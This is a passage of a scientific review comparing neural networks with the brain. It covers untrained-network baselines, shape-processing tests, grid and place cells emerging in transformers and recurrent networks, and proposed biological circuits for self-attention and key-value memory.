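Untrained networks also predict brain activity to some extent, so part of a trained network's score may not come from learning. An untrained network's weights are random, but its features still preserve some information about the image. If two images have similar pixels, a random weighted sum of those pixels will tend to give them similar values. A CNN also applies the same random filters locally across the image, so its features preserve much of the layout. A regression can then pick out the features that help predict brain activity.

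How much of a prediction score a network can reach without training depends on the brain region and the architecture. Leutenegger reported that an untrained CNN could match human V1 better than the same network trained by backpropagation. Gokce and Schrimpf also found high scores for some untrained CNNs. Raugel and colleagues followed a ViT through training and found that it started with about a third of its eventual score.

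Chen and Bonner tested whether untrained networks could account for their universal dimensions. They scored 20 CNNs, which differed only in their random starting weights, before and after training. The untrained networks shared some dimensions, which must have come from the images and the architecture, but these were much less similar to the brain than the dimensions the trained networks shared. Architecture alone therefore cannot explain the best matches. Claims about learning depend on how much a score improves with training, which studies leave out when they report only the final score.

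### The dispute over natural images

The broadest challenge to this research came from Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (*Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, 2023). They argued that good predictions on collections of photographs are weak evidence about mechanism, because the photographs differ in many uncontrolled ways. In ordinary photographs of cats, for example, a cat's shape and its fur nearly always appear together. If a brain recognised cats by shape and a network recognised them by texture, the network's features could still predict the brain's responses. To separate the two cues, an experimenter has to change one and hold the other constant, as psychologists have done for decades. Bowers and colleagues argued that networks do badly when researchers test them in this way.

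In one reply printed alongside the article, Tal Golan and colleagues argued that neural networks are a language for expressing many hypotheses, so the failure of one network is a reason to build another rather than give up on networks. In another, James DiCarlo and colleagues argued that the field needs models that can take any image as input, and a common scale for comparing them. That scale would exclude a theory that explains one experiment but cannot process a photograph.

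In 2024, Gaurav Malhotra and Bowers also claimed that networks predict IT largely because they process the backgrounds of images. Feather and colleagues replied that IT neurons carry information about more than an object's category, so a good model of IT should do the same. They think the critics were wrong not to check how much of this information one animal's IT shares with another's.

That answers the specific objection about backgrounds, but not the general one. A network and a brain can both respond to backgrounds but use different cues, and a higher score on the same photographs would not reveal the difference. Still, the two sides disagree less than the tone of the debate suggests. Feather and colleagues accept controlled experiments as one form of their test, provided that researchers also measure how much people differ from one another. Höfling and colleagues, who built their work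 on the NeuroAI Turing Test, cite Bowers in calling for rigorous causal tests.

### Where models and people part

Shape perception is a good place to look for such differences, because people rely heavily on the arrangement of an object's parts. In 2022, Nicholas Baker and James Elder cut silhouettes of animals in half, flipped the bottom half and joined the pieces again. This kept the local outline but disrupted the overall shape. They concluded that deep networks fail to capture human sensitivity to overall shape. The method doesn't work for symmetrical silhouettes, because flipping half of one changes nothing.

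*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) introduces a cleaner test. The researchers used an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that form one animal in one arrangement and a different animal in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. Only the arrangement of the pieces distinguishes the two animals. A network gets credit for a pair only if it identifies both, which guessing among the nine possible animals would achieve once in 81 attempts. People took the same test, seeing each picture for three-quarters of a second.

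The 86 networks varied enormously, as these examples show:

| Network | Pairs solved |
|---|---|
| BagNet-33, a CNN limited to small areas of the image | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50, a standard CNN | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labelled images | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14, a self-supervised ViT | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained on images and captions | 77.8% |

The best networks approached the human score, so it is no longer true that deep networks in general lack this ability. But accuracy on ordinary photographs does not predict this ability. The ViT trained on labelled images and the SigLIP ViT have the same basic design and almost the same ImageNet accuracy (76% and 75%).

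Two networks can also have similar prediction scores when one is much better at using the arrangement of parts. In the EEG comparison by Baghel and colleagues, a ResNet-50 and a version of DINOv2 predicted the human response almost equally well, but in the anagram test DINOv2 solved more than three times as many pairs as ResNet-50. Natural photographs seldom require a network to use the arrangement of parts alone, so scores on a benchmark made of them depend little on that ability.

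An older behavioural test can also mislead. It uses pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People go by shape about 95% of the time, while a standard ResNet-50 goes by texture 70% to 80% of the time. Training on images with altered textures makes networks choose shape more often, but Doshi and colleagues found that this training barely improved their performance on the anagrams. The networks had apparently learned to rely less on texture without getting much better at recognising shape.

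The researchers also interfered with self-attention. When they restricted each patch in one of DINOv2's middle layers to information from patches one or two steps away, its anagram score fell sharply. When they blocked those nearby patches and left the distant ones available, the score changed little. The ViT trained on labelled images depended much less on distant patches. Self-attention makes long-range comparisons possible in both networks, but whether a network relies on them depends on its training.

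## Grid cells and place cells in trained networks

A regression that combines thousands of units can predict brain activity even if no single unit resembles a neuron. Research on navigation allows a closer comparison, because some neurons in the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex have firing patterns so distinctive that researchers can look for them in individual units of a network. Whittington and colleagues found several of these patterns in a modified transformer.

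### Spatial cells and the grid score

To identify these neurons, researchers record from an animal as it wanders around an enclosure. They divide the floor into small squares and plot each neuron's average firing rate in each square, which gives a rate map.

| Type | When it fires |
|---|---|
| Place cell | The animal is in one or a few spots |
| Grid cell | The animal is at any of many spots that form a triangular lattice |
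| Band cell | The animal is on any of a set of parallel stripes |
| Border cell | The animal is near a wall or edge |
| Head-direction cell | The animal's head points in a particular direction, wherever the animal is |

Grid cells come in modules, as Dorrell and Whittington (2026) explain in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* The cells in a module fire in lattices that have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted so that together they cover the floor. A rodent has only a few modules. When the animal enters a new environment, its place cells "remap", so two that fired at neighbouring spots may now fire far apart, but grid cells that fired at neighbouring spots still do.

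*Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) describes hippocampal and entorhinal neurons that respond to physical space and also fire at one or several points along a scale of sound frequencies.

Deciding whether a unit is grid-like takes a numerical score. Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, follow the usual procedure. They slide a copy of the rate map over the original and record how well the two correlate at each shift. For a grid cell, the resulting picture has a central peak with six others around it. Rotating the picture by 60° or 120° puts the six peaks back on top of one another, while rotating it by 30°, 90° or 150° puts them in the gaps. This gives

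grid score = min(r₆₀, r₁₂₀) − max(r₃₀, r₉₀, r₁₅₀)

where r₆₀ is the correlation between the picture and a copy rotated by 60°, and so on. With invented numbers, three patterns might score as follows:

| Pattern | r₃₀ | r₆₀ | r₉₀ | r₁₂₀ | r₁₅₀ | Grid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangular lattice | −0.3 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.9 |
| Square lattice | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.9 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −1.1 |
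| Stripes | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 |

Researchers generally call a cell a grid cell if it scores above a cutoff between 0.3 and 0.5. The number of grid cells counted in a network can depend heavily on the cutoff.

### Path integration

An animal that walks ten steps north, four east and ten south can work out that it is four steps east of where it started, even in the dark. Keeping track of position from one's own movements is called path integration. Small errors add up over a long walk, so animals also need landmarks to correct them.

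Dorrell and Whittington explain why grid cells suit this task. Suppose a corridor has 12 positions. With one place cell for each position, updating is easy, because the active cell and the movement together determine which cell should be active next, but this takes 12 cells. Two groups of grid cells, one whose pattern repeats every three positions and one whose pattern repeats every four, need only seven cells, because no combination of active cells recurs within the 12 positions. Adding a third group that repeats every five positions would cover 60 positions with 12 cells. Updating is still easy, because a step forward always moves the activity in each group on by one cell.

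The regular spacing lets the brain use the same updating rule everywhere. Cells that fired at several irregularly scattered positions would save just as many neurons, but the brain would need a separate rule for each combination of active cells, and those rules would not work in another corridor.

Experiments on animals support this account. In mice, removing a type of receptor from the region that includes the entorhinal cortex disrupted grid cells but left other spatial cells intact, and the mice became worse at path integration. In standard circuit models, cells that respond to both position and direction of movement move activity from one grid cell to the next. The entorhinal cortex contains such cells, and estimates of their connections match the shifted pattern the models require.

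### The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine

In 2020, James Whittington, Timothy Behrens and others published the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, a model of the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex. It is named after Edward Tolman, who proposed that rats form cognitive maps, and Howard Eichenbaum, who studied memory in the hippocampus.

The machine moves around a set of linked locations, such as a square grid, and each location has a randomly chosen sensation, such as "cat". After each action, the machine has to predict the next sensation. It sometimes reaches a familiar location by a link it has never used, so memorising sequences is not enough. It also has to learn, for example, that going north, east, south and west leads back to the start. This rule holds in every environment, while the sensations differ, so the machine can learn the rule over many environments and then memorise the sensations in each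 new one.

In a real room, nearby places look alike, and that similarity alone could make a unit respond to one area. When each location's sensation is random, nearby places are no more alike than distant ones, so any spatial pattern in the units must come from how the locations connect.

The machine represents its position as a vector g and its current sensation as a vector x. Each action a, such as "north", has its own learned matrix Wₐ, which updates the position:

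new g = σ(g Wₐ)

where σ is a simple function applied to each entry. This is the path-integration step. To store what it senses at a location, the machine multiplies every entry of x by every entry of g and arranges the products in one long vector p. It then adds p to its memory by a Hebbian rule, which strengthens the connection between any two units in proportion to the product of their activities:

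M = Σ pᵢᵀpᵢ

where pᵢ is the i-th stored pairing.

### From associative memory to self-attention

Whittington and colleagues showed in four steps that recalling a sensation from M has nearly the same form as self-attention.

1. The machine recalls memories by multiplying a query vector q by M. Because M is a sum over the stored pairings, the result is qM = Σ (q · pᵢ) pᵢ. Each memory therefore contributes in proportion to how well it matches the query.

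2. Before it makes a prediction, the machine knows where it expects to be but not what it will sense there. It builds q from its position g and puts ones in place of the sensation. The match q · pᵢ then equals (g · gᵢ) times the sum of the entries of xᵢ.

3. To extract the sensation, the machine adds up the recalled pairings over all the entries of the position vector. Each memory contributes its sensation xᵢ, multiplied by its match from step 2 and by the sum of the entries of gᵢ.

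4. If the two sums are the same for every memory, they combine into one constant, α. Stacking the stored positions as the rows of G and the stored sensations as the rows of X gives

recalled x = α (g Gᵀ) X

Self-attention with the current position as the query, earlier positions as the keys and earlier sensations as the values would be

recalled x = softmax(g Gᵀ / √d) X

The two formulas differ only in the softmax and the scaling. However, the derivation covers a single retrieval step with no nonlinearity, while the machine repeats the step and applies a nonlinear function each time. Step 4 also assumes that the sums are roughly constant. Whittington and colleagues argue that training would make them so, since otherwise the machine would favour some memories over others, but they do not prove it.

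### A walk round a ring

A ring of four places, with invented position codes, shows how this works. The places contain a bell, a lamp, a door and a fern. The code for the first place is (2, 0), and each forward step turns a code (a, b) into (−b, a), which is a quarter-turn. Walking round the ring therefore gives the codes (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2), and a fourth step brings the code back to (2, 0). The model compares this code with the four it has stored:

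| Place | Stored position (key) | Stored sensation (value) | Dot product with (2, 0) | Divided by √2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | Bell | 4 | 2.83 | 0.89 |
| 2 | (0, 2) | Lamp | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 3 | (−2, 0) | Door | −4 | −2.83 | 0.00 |
| 4 | (0, −2) | Fern | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

The model recalls mostly the bell. The original machine has no softmax and would use the dot products as weights, but the bell would still have the largest weight.

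Now suppose the model steps backward from the first place, a transition it has never made and so could not have memorised. A backward step turns (a, b) into (b, −a), so the new code is (0, −2) and the model correctly predicts the fern. It can do this because its position codes follow the shape of the ring.

An ordinary position code follows token order, so the return to the bell would count as the fifth observation and match none of the first four.

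### What the transformer version learned

Whittington and colleagues then built a transformer that uses the softmax formula and trained it to predict sensations in many environments with the same layout. Some units in its position code developed triangular lattices like those of grid cells, and others developed stripes like those of band cells. Grid-like units appeared with two choices of σ, and also in environments where each location had six neighbours instead of four.

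To find place cells, the researchers pictured self-attention as a circuit with one "memory neuron" for each stored memory, whose activity is its softmax weight. In the ring example, the memory neuron for the bell has a weight of 0.89 at the first place and almost none elsewhere, so its rate map has a single peak. The memory neurons also remapped at random between environments.

The place-like units are less surprising than the grid-like ones. The model recalls memories by position and stores a new memory only when it has no similar one, so a memory neuron will almost inevitably respond to one location. The model's place-like units also remap randomly, whereas real place cells tend to move to locations that fit the firing of particular grid cells. Whittington and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus might also contain a second group of cells that inherit their firing from grid cells, which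 would produce this tendency across the population.

The transformer version learned from far fewer examples than the original machine, and each training update took less time. The researchers measured learning at locations the models had already visited but now reached by new links. They call the difference "stark" but say the comparison was not fair, because they had not optimised the original code for learning speed. They also stopped training after 20,000 updates, whereas the original machine can need up to 50,000.

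### Do ordinary transformers develop these cells?

The modified transformer differs from an ordinary one in ways that matter for the result.

| | Ordinary transformer | Transformer of Whittington and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys | Two different projections of content and position together | One shared projection of position alone |
| Values | A projection of content and position together | A projection of the sensation alone |
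| Position code | Depends on the place in the sequence | Depends on the actions taken so far |

The last and most important difference is that the position code comes from a recurrent network with the same update rule as the original machine. The grid-like units are in that network, and self-attention only uses the code it receives. The result therefore shows that self-attention can work with grid cells, but not that it produces them.

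Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2023) came closest to testing this directly in *Transformer as a hippocampal memory consolidation model based on NMDAR-inspired nonlinearity*. They trained a transformer with recurrent position codes on a similar task and observed grid cells. When they removed the recurrent connection, grid cells did not appear and the model's predictions got worse. This supports the view that the recurrent code is essential, but they report this result only briefly in an appendix and give no counts.

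Their main experiment concerned place-like units in the transformer's feed-forward layers. The model could attend only to its last 64 steps, so predicting what was at other locations required it to have learned the map during training. Kim and colleagues varied a setting, α, in the function that the feed-forward units apply to their input:

output = x / (1 + αe⁻ˣ)

The function imitates the NMDA receptor, a channel in nerve cells that the hippocampus needs to form lasting memories. When α is zero, the function's output equals its input. At that setting, the model could still recall recently visited locations, but it was much worse at learning the maps. Raising α improved its long-term memory and made the feed-forward units more place-like. Since α changed both, the experiment does not establish that the place-like units store the maps.

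*From Text to Space* (2025) studied a transformer with ordinary position codes, the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B, as it navigated a board of 25 squares from written descriptions. Some units were active when the agent was in a particular square, but no unit tracked the same square across every way of describing the board, so those units may have responded to the wording. The model did contain some information about location that was not tied to one format, but not in the form of place cells.

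In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained a small transformer similar to GPT-2 to find rewards in 5-by-5 environments. Once the model had explored a new environment with unfamiliar sensory inputs, it could often go straight to the reward after encountering it only once. It took shortcuts in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random choices, and some of these shortcuts led through locations it had not visited. Fang and Rajan compare the model's representations to computations that neuroscientists attribute to the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex. A transformer can evidently learn something about the layout of a space without the special position code, but finding shortcuts does not require grid cells.

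The special code does help with larger spaces. In *MapFormers*, Rambaud, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) trained transformers on a version of the prediction task without labelling which tokens were actions. A four-layer transformer with rotary position codes, a common type that depends only on the order of the tokens, was correct on 82% of return visits. In a larger environment with longer walks, this fell to 68%. A single-layer MapFormer, which learns how far each token should move its position code, scored 99% to 100% in both environments. It learned to treat opposite actions as opposite movements and to ignore observations when updating its position. A larger version trained on web text predicted words slightly better than a comparable transformer with rotary codes (perplexity 18.8 against 19.1).

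In vision transformers, the position code can look more like band cells than grid cells. *Neural strategy of cognitive map representation informs position encoding in visual transformer* (Chu, He and colleagues, 2026) analysed rotary codes for images, which handle horizontal and vertical position separately. These codes can represent two patches as closer together when they share a row or column than when they are the same distance apart diagonally. Engineers designed this band-like code; the network did not learn it. When Chu and colleagues replaced the two directions with sets of three directions 120° apart, the distortion fell more than eightfold. Their grid-inspired codes also improved recognition on five image datasets. Neuroscience thus improved a transformer by supplying a property of grid cells that the ordinary code lacked.

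None of these results shows an ordinary transformer developing grid cells.

### What does it prove if grid cells emerge?

Researchers had already found grid-like units in recurrent networks, and they still disagree about what those results mean. Dorrell and Whittington review the main studies. In 2018, Cueva and Wei trained recurrent networks to report their position from a series of movements. Some units developed stripes or lattices, though the lattices were often square. That year, Banino and colleagues also found grid-like units in a larger network that had learned to navigate. Sorscher and colleagues later questioned whether those units were any more grid-like than smoothed random noise.

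Sorscher and colleagues obtained clear triangular lattices by training recurrent networks to predict the activity of simulated place cells. Each simulated cell's activity peaked at one location and dipped in a ring around it. This shape favours spatial patterns of one wavelength. Stripes of that wavelength can run in any direction, and three sets of stripes at 60° to one another add up to a triangular lattice. This lattice is the best solution if the units cannot have negative activity.

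Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete objected in 2022 that the grid cells came from such design choices rather than from path integration. Many networks learned to path-integrate without developing grid cells. Sorscher and colleagues replied that these failures matched their theory's earlier predictions about when the lattices would appear.

Dorrell and Whittington do not think that sensitivity to the settings is a decisive objection, since the brain might have the right settings. They take the objection about simulated place cells more seriously. A plain peak fits the activity of real place cells better than a peak with a ring around it, and many of the more realistic shapes do not produce grid cells in these networks. This weakens the claim that path integration alone is enough to produce grid cells, but it does not refute the claim that grid cells are useful for path integration.

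Other objectives can also produce triangular lattices, so a lattice does not show which objective a system learned from. Chu and colleagues gave a network coordinates instead of movements and trained it to keep nearby locations the right distance apart in its internal activity. Grid-like units appeared when they measured distance in a straight line, and band-like units appeared when they measured it along horizontal and vertical steps, as on city streets. *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that recurrent networks trained to predict will learn path integration and then triangular codes, because a good code should treat all directions alike.

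Dorrell and Whittington argue that the arrangement of cells into modules is a better clue. Objectives like the distance-preserving one tend to produce lattices with different orientations, whereas the lattices in a real module share the same orientation. Adding path integration aligns them in the models too. The review also reports which codes work best when neurons are scarce and cannot have negative activity. In this table, the "simple" measure keeps rewarding a code for separating locations that are already easy to tell apart, while the "flexible" measure rewards it only for separating locations that are still easy to confuse.

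| Measure of how well the code separates locations | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Place cells | One module of grid cells |
| Flexible | Place cells with several irregular fields | Several modules of grid cells |

With plenty of neurons, ordinary place cells are best in every case. On this account, grid cells are the most efficient code for path integration but not for position. The transformer of Whittington and colleagues fits this account only in part, because they built separate modules into the network.

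A network can match the brain's firing patterns well and still use a different mechanism, and path integration may be the clearest case. In standard recurrent networks, the band-like units seem to do the path integration, and the networks can do it without their grid cells. The brain appears instead to use the cells that respond to both position and direction. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that the networks and the brain probably use "fundamentally different path-integration mechanisms".

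Simulations by Chu and colleagues suggest why a network might rely on band cells rather than grid cells to track position. A band-cell circuit with 225 neurons tracked position about as accurately as a grid-cell circuit with 900. Chu and colleagues propose that band cells integrate movement while grid cells represent distance. However, disrupting grid cells in the mouse experiment impaired path integration, which is hard to reconcile with a strict division.

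Place cells are even weaker evidence of a shared mechanism. In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love showed scenes from a virtual environment to networks designed for object recognition. Many units resembled place, border and head-direction cells, even in networks with random weights. The researchers could still decode location after excluding these units. Nearby spots offer similar views, and even an untrained network responds similarly to similar images, so a unit can easily respond most strongly in one area. A regular lattice is much harder to get by accident, though the doubts about Banino's network show that a positive grid score is not always enough to establish one.

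### Grid and place cells from a single objective

Wang and colleagues address the objection about simulated place cells by leaving them out. Their work builds on *Time Makes Space* (2024), in which a recurrent network developed place-like units while reconstructing incomplete sensations. These units remapped between rooms and returned to their old pattern in familiar ones. When a network like this was joined to one that receives movement signals, the added units developed stripes or irregular patches rather than becoming grid cells.

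The successful model was a single recurrent network of 2,048 units trained to predict its next sensory input. It receives a partly masked version of its current sensory input, along with its speed and how far it has turned. Half the units receive this information directly, and the other half receive signals only from within the network. Each unit either excites all the units it connects to or inhibits all of them, as most neurons do (Dale's law). After training, 307 units were place-like and 58 were grid-like, and most of the grid-like units were in the half without direct input.

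Grid cells appeared less reliably than place cells. Ten more networks with different random seeds averaged 30 grid-like units (standard deviation 19) and 299 place-like units (standard deviation 5). Lowering the grid score cutoff from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the main network's count of grid-like units from 58 to 542. Wang and colleagues used the lower cutoff in their survey of 1,000 networks with different settings, so many of the grid patterns they counted would fail the usual test. Networks with heavily masked input did not develop grid patterns even at the lower cutoff. The survey did not test noise levels above 0.45, although the main experiments used 0.8 by default.

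When the researchers removed Dale's law, the number of grid-like units fell from 58 to 3. When they let each unit learn a constant offset to its activity, which can take over the role of inhibition, none remained. The objection that grid cells depend on particular design choices therefore applies here too, although Dale's law is easier to defend than the simulated place cells because it is a known property of neurons.

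By contrast, grid-like units still appeared when the researchers removed the movement signal. This counts against the view that grid cells come from path integration, but perhaps doesn't refute it, because sensations in the simulated room changed smoothly from place to place and the network could have inferred its movement from them.

The model also reproduces several findings from animals. Place cells appeared earlier in training than grid cells, as they do in young rats. When the simulated animal entered a maze of narrow corridors, its grid patterns broke up, then gradually recovered after it returned to the open room. In three dimensions, the grid-like units had locally ordered fields without a regular overall lattice, as in flying bats. These tests are more demanding than finding the right cells in one room, because the researchers did not train the network to reproduce any of the animal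 results. An important limitation is that all the model's grid cells belong to a single module, unlike the brain's.

Wang and colleagues describe their model as the first in which both grid cells and place cells emerge from one objective, without training towards either type or assuming that one already exists. Whether it is the first depends on how strictly one reads "one objective". In *Model of the Hippocampal Formation Explains the Coexistence of Grid Cells and Place Cells*, Lőrincz, Kiszlinger and Szirtes (2008) had already proposed how both could emerge at the same time, but they derived their account from several principles of efficient coding and prediction. The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, which Wang and colleagues leave out of their 2026 comparison with earlier theories, also learns both types by predicting sensations, but it has separate parts for position and memory and several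 terms in its loss.

The new network has no self-attention, but like language models, it is trained to predict the next item in a sequence. With suitable constraints, this training was enough to produce both grid-like and place-like units.

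## How brain tissue might compute attention

Whittington and colleagues linked self-attention to a model of the hippocampus, but their derivation doesn't show which cells or synapses would do the arithmetic. Other researchers have tried to work out which ones could.

Self-attention compares every query with every key, so it requires the whole input at once. A brain receives a sentence one word at a time and a scene one glance at a time, so to compute self-attention it must store the earlier keys and values for later queries.

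Neurons would also have difficulty comparing queries with keys. Suppose a key is a pattern of firing across a bundle of axons, and the bundle branches to several groups of neurons that each represent a different query. If each group receives the pattern through synapses of different strengths, each compares its query with a different version of the key. Ellwood (2024) points out in *Short-term Hebbian learning can implement transformer-like attention* that the strengths would have to be nearly identical across the groups, and that no known learning rule in the brain would achieve this.

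### Neurons and astrocytes

Kozachkov and colleagues handle storage by giving their circuit a writing phase and a reading phase. Softmax needs exp(k · q) for every pair of tokens, which seems to require the key and the query at the same moment. However, a wide layer of neurons with a suitable response function φ can approximate this number as an ordinary dot product:

exp(k · q) ≈ φ(k) · φ(q)

Random connections followed by a cosine or exponential response are enough. The output of attention for a query q is then

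output = Σ vᵢ (φ(kᵢ) · φ(q)) / Σ φ(kᵢ) · φ(q)

Since φ(q) is the same in every term, the circuit can add up everything else before the query arrives.

| Part of the formula | Part of the circuit |
|---|---|
| φ(kᵢ) and φ(q) | Firing of a hidden layer of neurons, during writing and reading respectively |
| vᵢ | Firing of the output neurons during writing |
| Sum of each vᵢ paired with its φ(kᵢ) | Strengths of the synapses from hidden to output neurons, which Hebbian plasticity builds up |
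| Sum of the φ(kᵢ) | Strengths of the connections from hidden neurons to astrocytes |
| Division by the lower sum | Astrocytes pool their calcium signals and scale down the synapses they wrap |

For "the cat slept", the three exponentials were 1.00, 7.39 and 2.72. When the query for "slept" arrives, the synapses deliver the values, each multiplied by its exponential, and these products add up to (37.2, 101.1). The astrocytes' signal is the sum of the exponentials, 1.00 + 7.39 + 2.72 = 11.11. Dividing (37.2, 101.1) by 11.11 gives (3.3, 9.1), the same output as before. Astrocytes could plausibly perform this division because a single human astrocyte can contact between 270,000 and 2 million synapses.

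In simulations, the circuit closely matched a transformer block once its hidden layer was five to ten times as wide as the token vectors. Kozachkov and colleagues also copied weights from a trained language model and a trained ViT into the circuit. With enough hidden neurons, the astrocyte signals matched the sums the transformers computed.

This proves that tissue could approximate self-attention if its cells behaved as they do in the model. One assumption is that connections from neurons to astrocytes can strengthen in under a second. When the paper appeared in 2023, experimenters had observed such plasticity but not at that speed, possibly because calcium imaging was too limited. The circuit also must receive each token twice, once to store it and once to use it as a query. A left-to-right version could do both as each word arrives, but to follow speech it would have to switch between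 storing and querying several times a second.

The same paper describes a version in which an inhibitory neuron does the division instead of astrocytes, though physiologists dispute whether that kind of inhibition really divides. To test the astrocyte version, Kozachkov and colleagues suggest silencing astrocytes in an animal's hippocampus during a memory task. If hippocampal activity still resembled a transformer's as much as before, that would count against the astrocyte version. A drop in resemblance would be weaker evidence for it, because silencing astrocytes could disrupt the hippocampus in many other ways.

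A follow-up, *Neuron–astrocyte associative memory*, describes a network that settles into states approximating the output of self-attention. The network can change smoothly into an associative memory, which recalls stored patterns from partial cues.

### Waves that hold the recent past

Ongoing activity, rather than synapses, could hold recent inputs. When a small spot of light appears, activity spreads outward across the visual cortex in a wave, and experimenters have recorded these waves in awake monkeys. Fewer than 1% of the neurons in a patch of cortex fire as a wave passes, so the wave can influence the response to new input without overwhelming it.

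Muller and colleagues point out that such a wave encodes both where and when the light appeared. If waves expanded by 0.2 mm per millisecond (an invented figure), a ring with a radius of 4 mm would mean that a light appeared 20 milliseconds ago at the position represented by the ring's centre. Several lights leave overlapping rings whose pattern depends on their order, so a single snapshot of the cortex contains information about the recent sequence of lights.

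That would provide a buffer, but attention also has to match queries with keys. For this, Muller and colleagues turn to state-space models, an alternative to transformers that resembles a linear recurrent network. The connection patterns in these models can also produce waves. But the versions they describe replace self-attention with a convolution, which weights past inputs by how long ago they arrived, whereas self-attention can weight them by content. So the proposal better explains how context could remain available than how the brain would select from it.

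Researchers have observed the waves, but their role in computation is a prediction. Some support comes from a simulated network with local connections and realistic delays, which used waves to predict its next inputs. Shuffling the network's connections left it unable to predict accurately, even with retraining.

Muller and colleagues expect that experimenters will be able to reconstruct earlier inputs from current activity in large populations of neurons. This would not be a very specific test, because most recurrent networks retain some trace of their past. They also expect neurons' voltages to contain more information than their sparse spikes, which is a more distinctive prediction. The waves' duration is also a problem, because the recorded waves cross much of a visual area in tens of milliseconds, while a sentence lasts for seconds. Muller and colleagues suggest that waves in the prefrontal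 cortex could preserve context for longer.

### Matching spikes at a synapse

Ellwood avoids the problem of distorted keys by representing each key as the timing of spikes in a single axon. Every branch of the axon carries the same spikes, so every neuron it contacts receives the same key, however strong the synapse.

The receiving neuron's spikes represent the query. They travel back into its dendrites, where other axons are delivering keys. Calcium enters a synapse when an incoming spike arrives just before a returning one, so it builds up where the two spike trains match. Synapses with enough calcium become about eight times stronger for a few seconds. The axons then transmit their values, but only those with strengthened synapses can make the neuron fire. Its output therefore copies the value that belongs to the matching key.

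Ellwood tested this in a detailed simulation of a cortical neuron with 150 incoming axons. One axon matched the query, and the other 149 fired at random. The threshold for strengthening was high enough to exclude all the random axons in 90% of runs.

| Time allowed for matching | Matching axon passed the threshold |
|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 45% |
| 1 second | 82% |
| 2 seconds | 98% |

People hear several words in two seconds, so reliable matching may be too slow for speech. The neuron also selects by a threshold, whereas softmax produces a weighted average. Ellwood doubts that the scheme would work if thousands of independent axons contacted the same dendrites, because the chance of a false match grows with each additional axon.

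The greatest difficulty is the eightfold strengthening. Ellwood knew of no experimental evidence for a large, rapid increase that depends on the receiving neuron's activity. Large short-term increases do occur, but they seem to originate on the sending side of the synapse, where they could not depend on a match. The simulation shows that the mechanism would work if synapses could strengthen in the required way.

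### Queries, keys and values in the layers of the cortex

More recent proposals start from the anatomy of the cortex, which has six layers of cells arranged in repeating vertical columns. Granier and Senn (2025), in *Multihead self-attention in cortico-thalamic circuits*, assign the keys and values to pyramidal cells in the upper layers and the current query to those in the deeper layers. König and Negrello (2026), in *The neuroscience of transformers*, instead propose that queries arrive as feedback from higher areas, keys travel along horizontal connections between columns, and values come up from layer 4, the main entry point for sensory signals.

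The two accounts also differ on what corresponds to an attention head. Granier and Senn assign different heads to different cortical areas, while König and Negrello assign them to groups of neurons within one column. Cortical anatomy evidently allows more than one mapping, so a plausible mapping is weak evidence that the cortex performs attention.

*Pyramidal Columns Acting as Attention Heads* (2026) asks whether neurons could achieve the same functional organisation as a transformer by different physical means and with different mathematics. This idea is more plausible than neurons literally copying the transformer's matrix operations, but it is also harder to refute.

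König and Negrello make testable predictions. Signs of a match in the dendrites should come first, followed by competition among inhibitory neurons, then by a change in how strongly the values get through. They also propose an experiment in which participants sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. Disrupting feedback should make it hard to switch rules, while disrupting horizontal connections should make it hard to match the cards even when the participant still has the right rule. They say that researchers first need to build a working model and confirm that its parts play these roles.

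*Implementation of a Cortico-Thalamic Transformer for understanding Language Processing* presents a small model based on Granier and Senn's circuit, designed to generate activity that researchers can compare with recordings of people doing a language task.

Jalil, Qazi and Iqbal (2026), in *Neural Attention Maps Alignment in Vision Transformers and Mammalian Visual Cortex*, found that attention maps in image models corresponded significantly to recorded activity in the mouse visual cortex. Convolutional maps did too, so the match is not specific to attention. Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, cite a 2026 study by Babu and colleagues as evidence that cortical areas perform attention-like computation directly. Westerhoff and colleagues' own experiments compare the thalamus to a router that chooses which transformer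 layers to run for each input. In their main setup, the router's first choice was always the ordinary sequence of layers, and they conclude that a working counterpart to the thalamus "remains to be found".

### Memory with separate keys and values

A looser version of the idea has more evidence from living brains. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, argue that the brain stores what it uses to find a memory (the key) separately from the memory's content (the value). A book's index similarly helps a reader find a subject without containing the text about it. In their account, the hippocampus stores the keys and the neocortex stores the values.

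Storing keys and values separately is useful because keys should be easy to tell apart, while values should be accurate. In a small simulation, Gershman and colleagues trained pairs of keys and values to recall one of two items. The keys for the two items moved to opposite corners of the space, and the values moved towards the correct answers.

Winocur and colleagues gave rats a shock in one chamber. Rats tested the next day froze there but not in a second chamber, while rats tested a week later froze in both. Briefly returning rats to the first chamber restored the distinction, but not in rats with damage to the hippocampus. On the key-value reinterpretation of this result, the damage had removed the keys needed to find that particular memory.

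People can often tell whether they know the answer to a trivia question faster than they can produce it. This also fits a key-value account of memory, in which a query could match a key before the value is retrieved.

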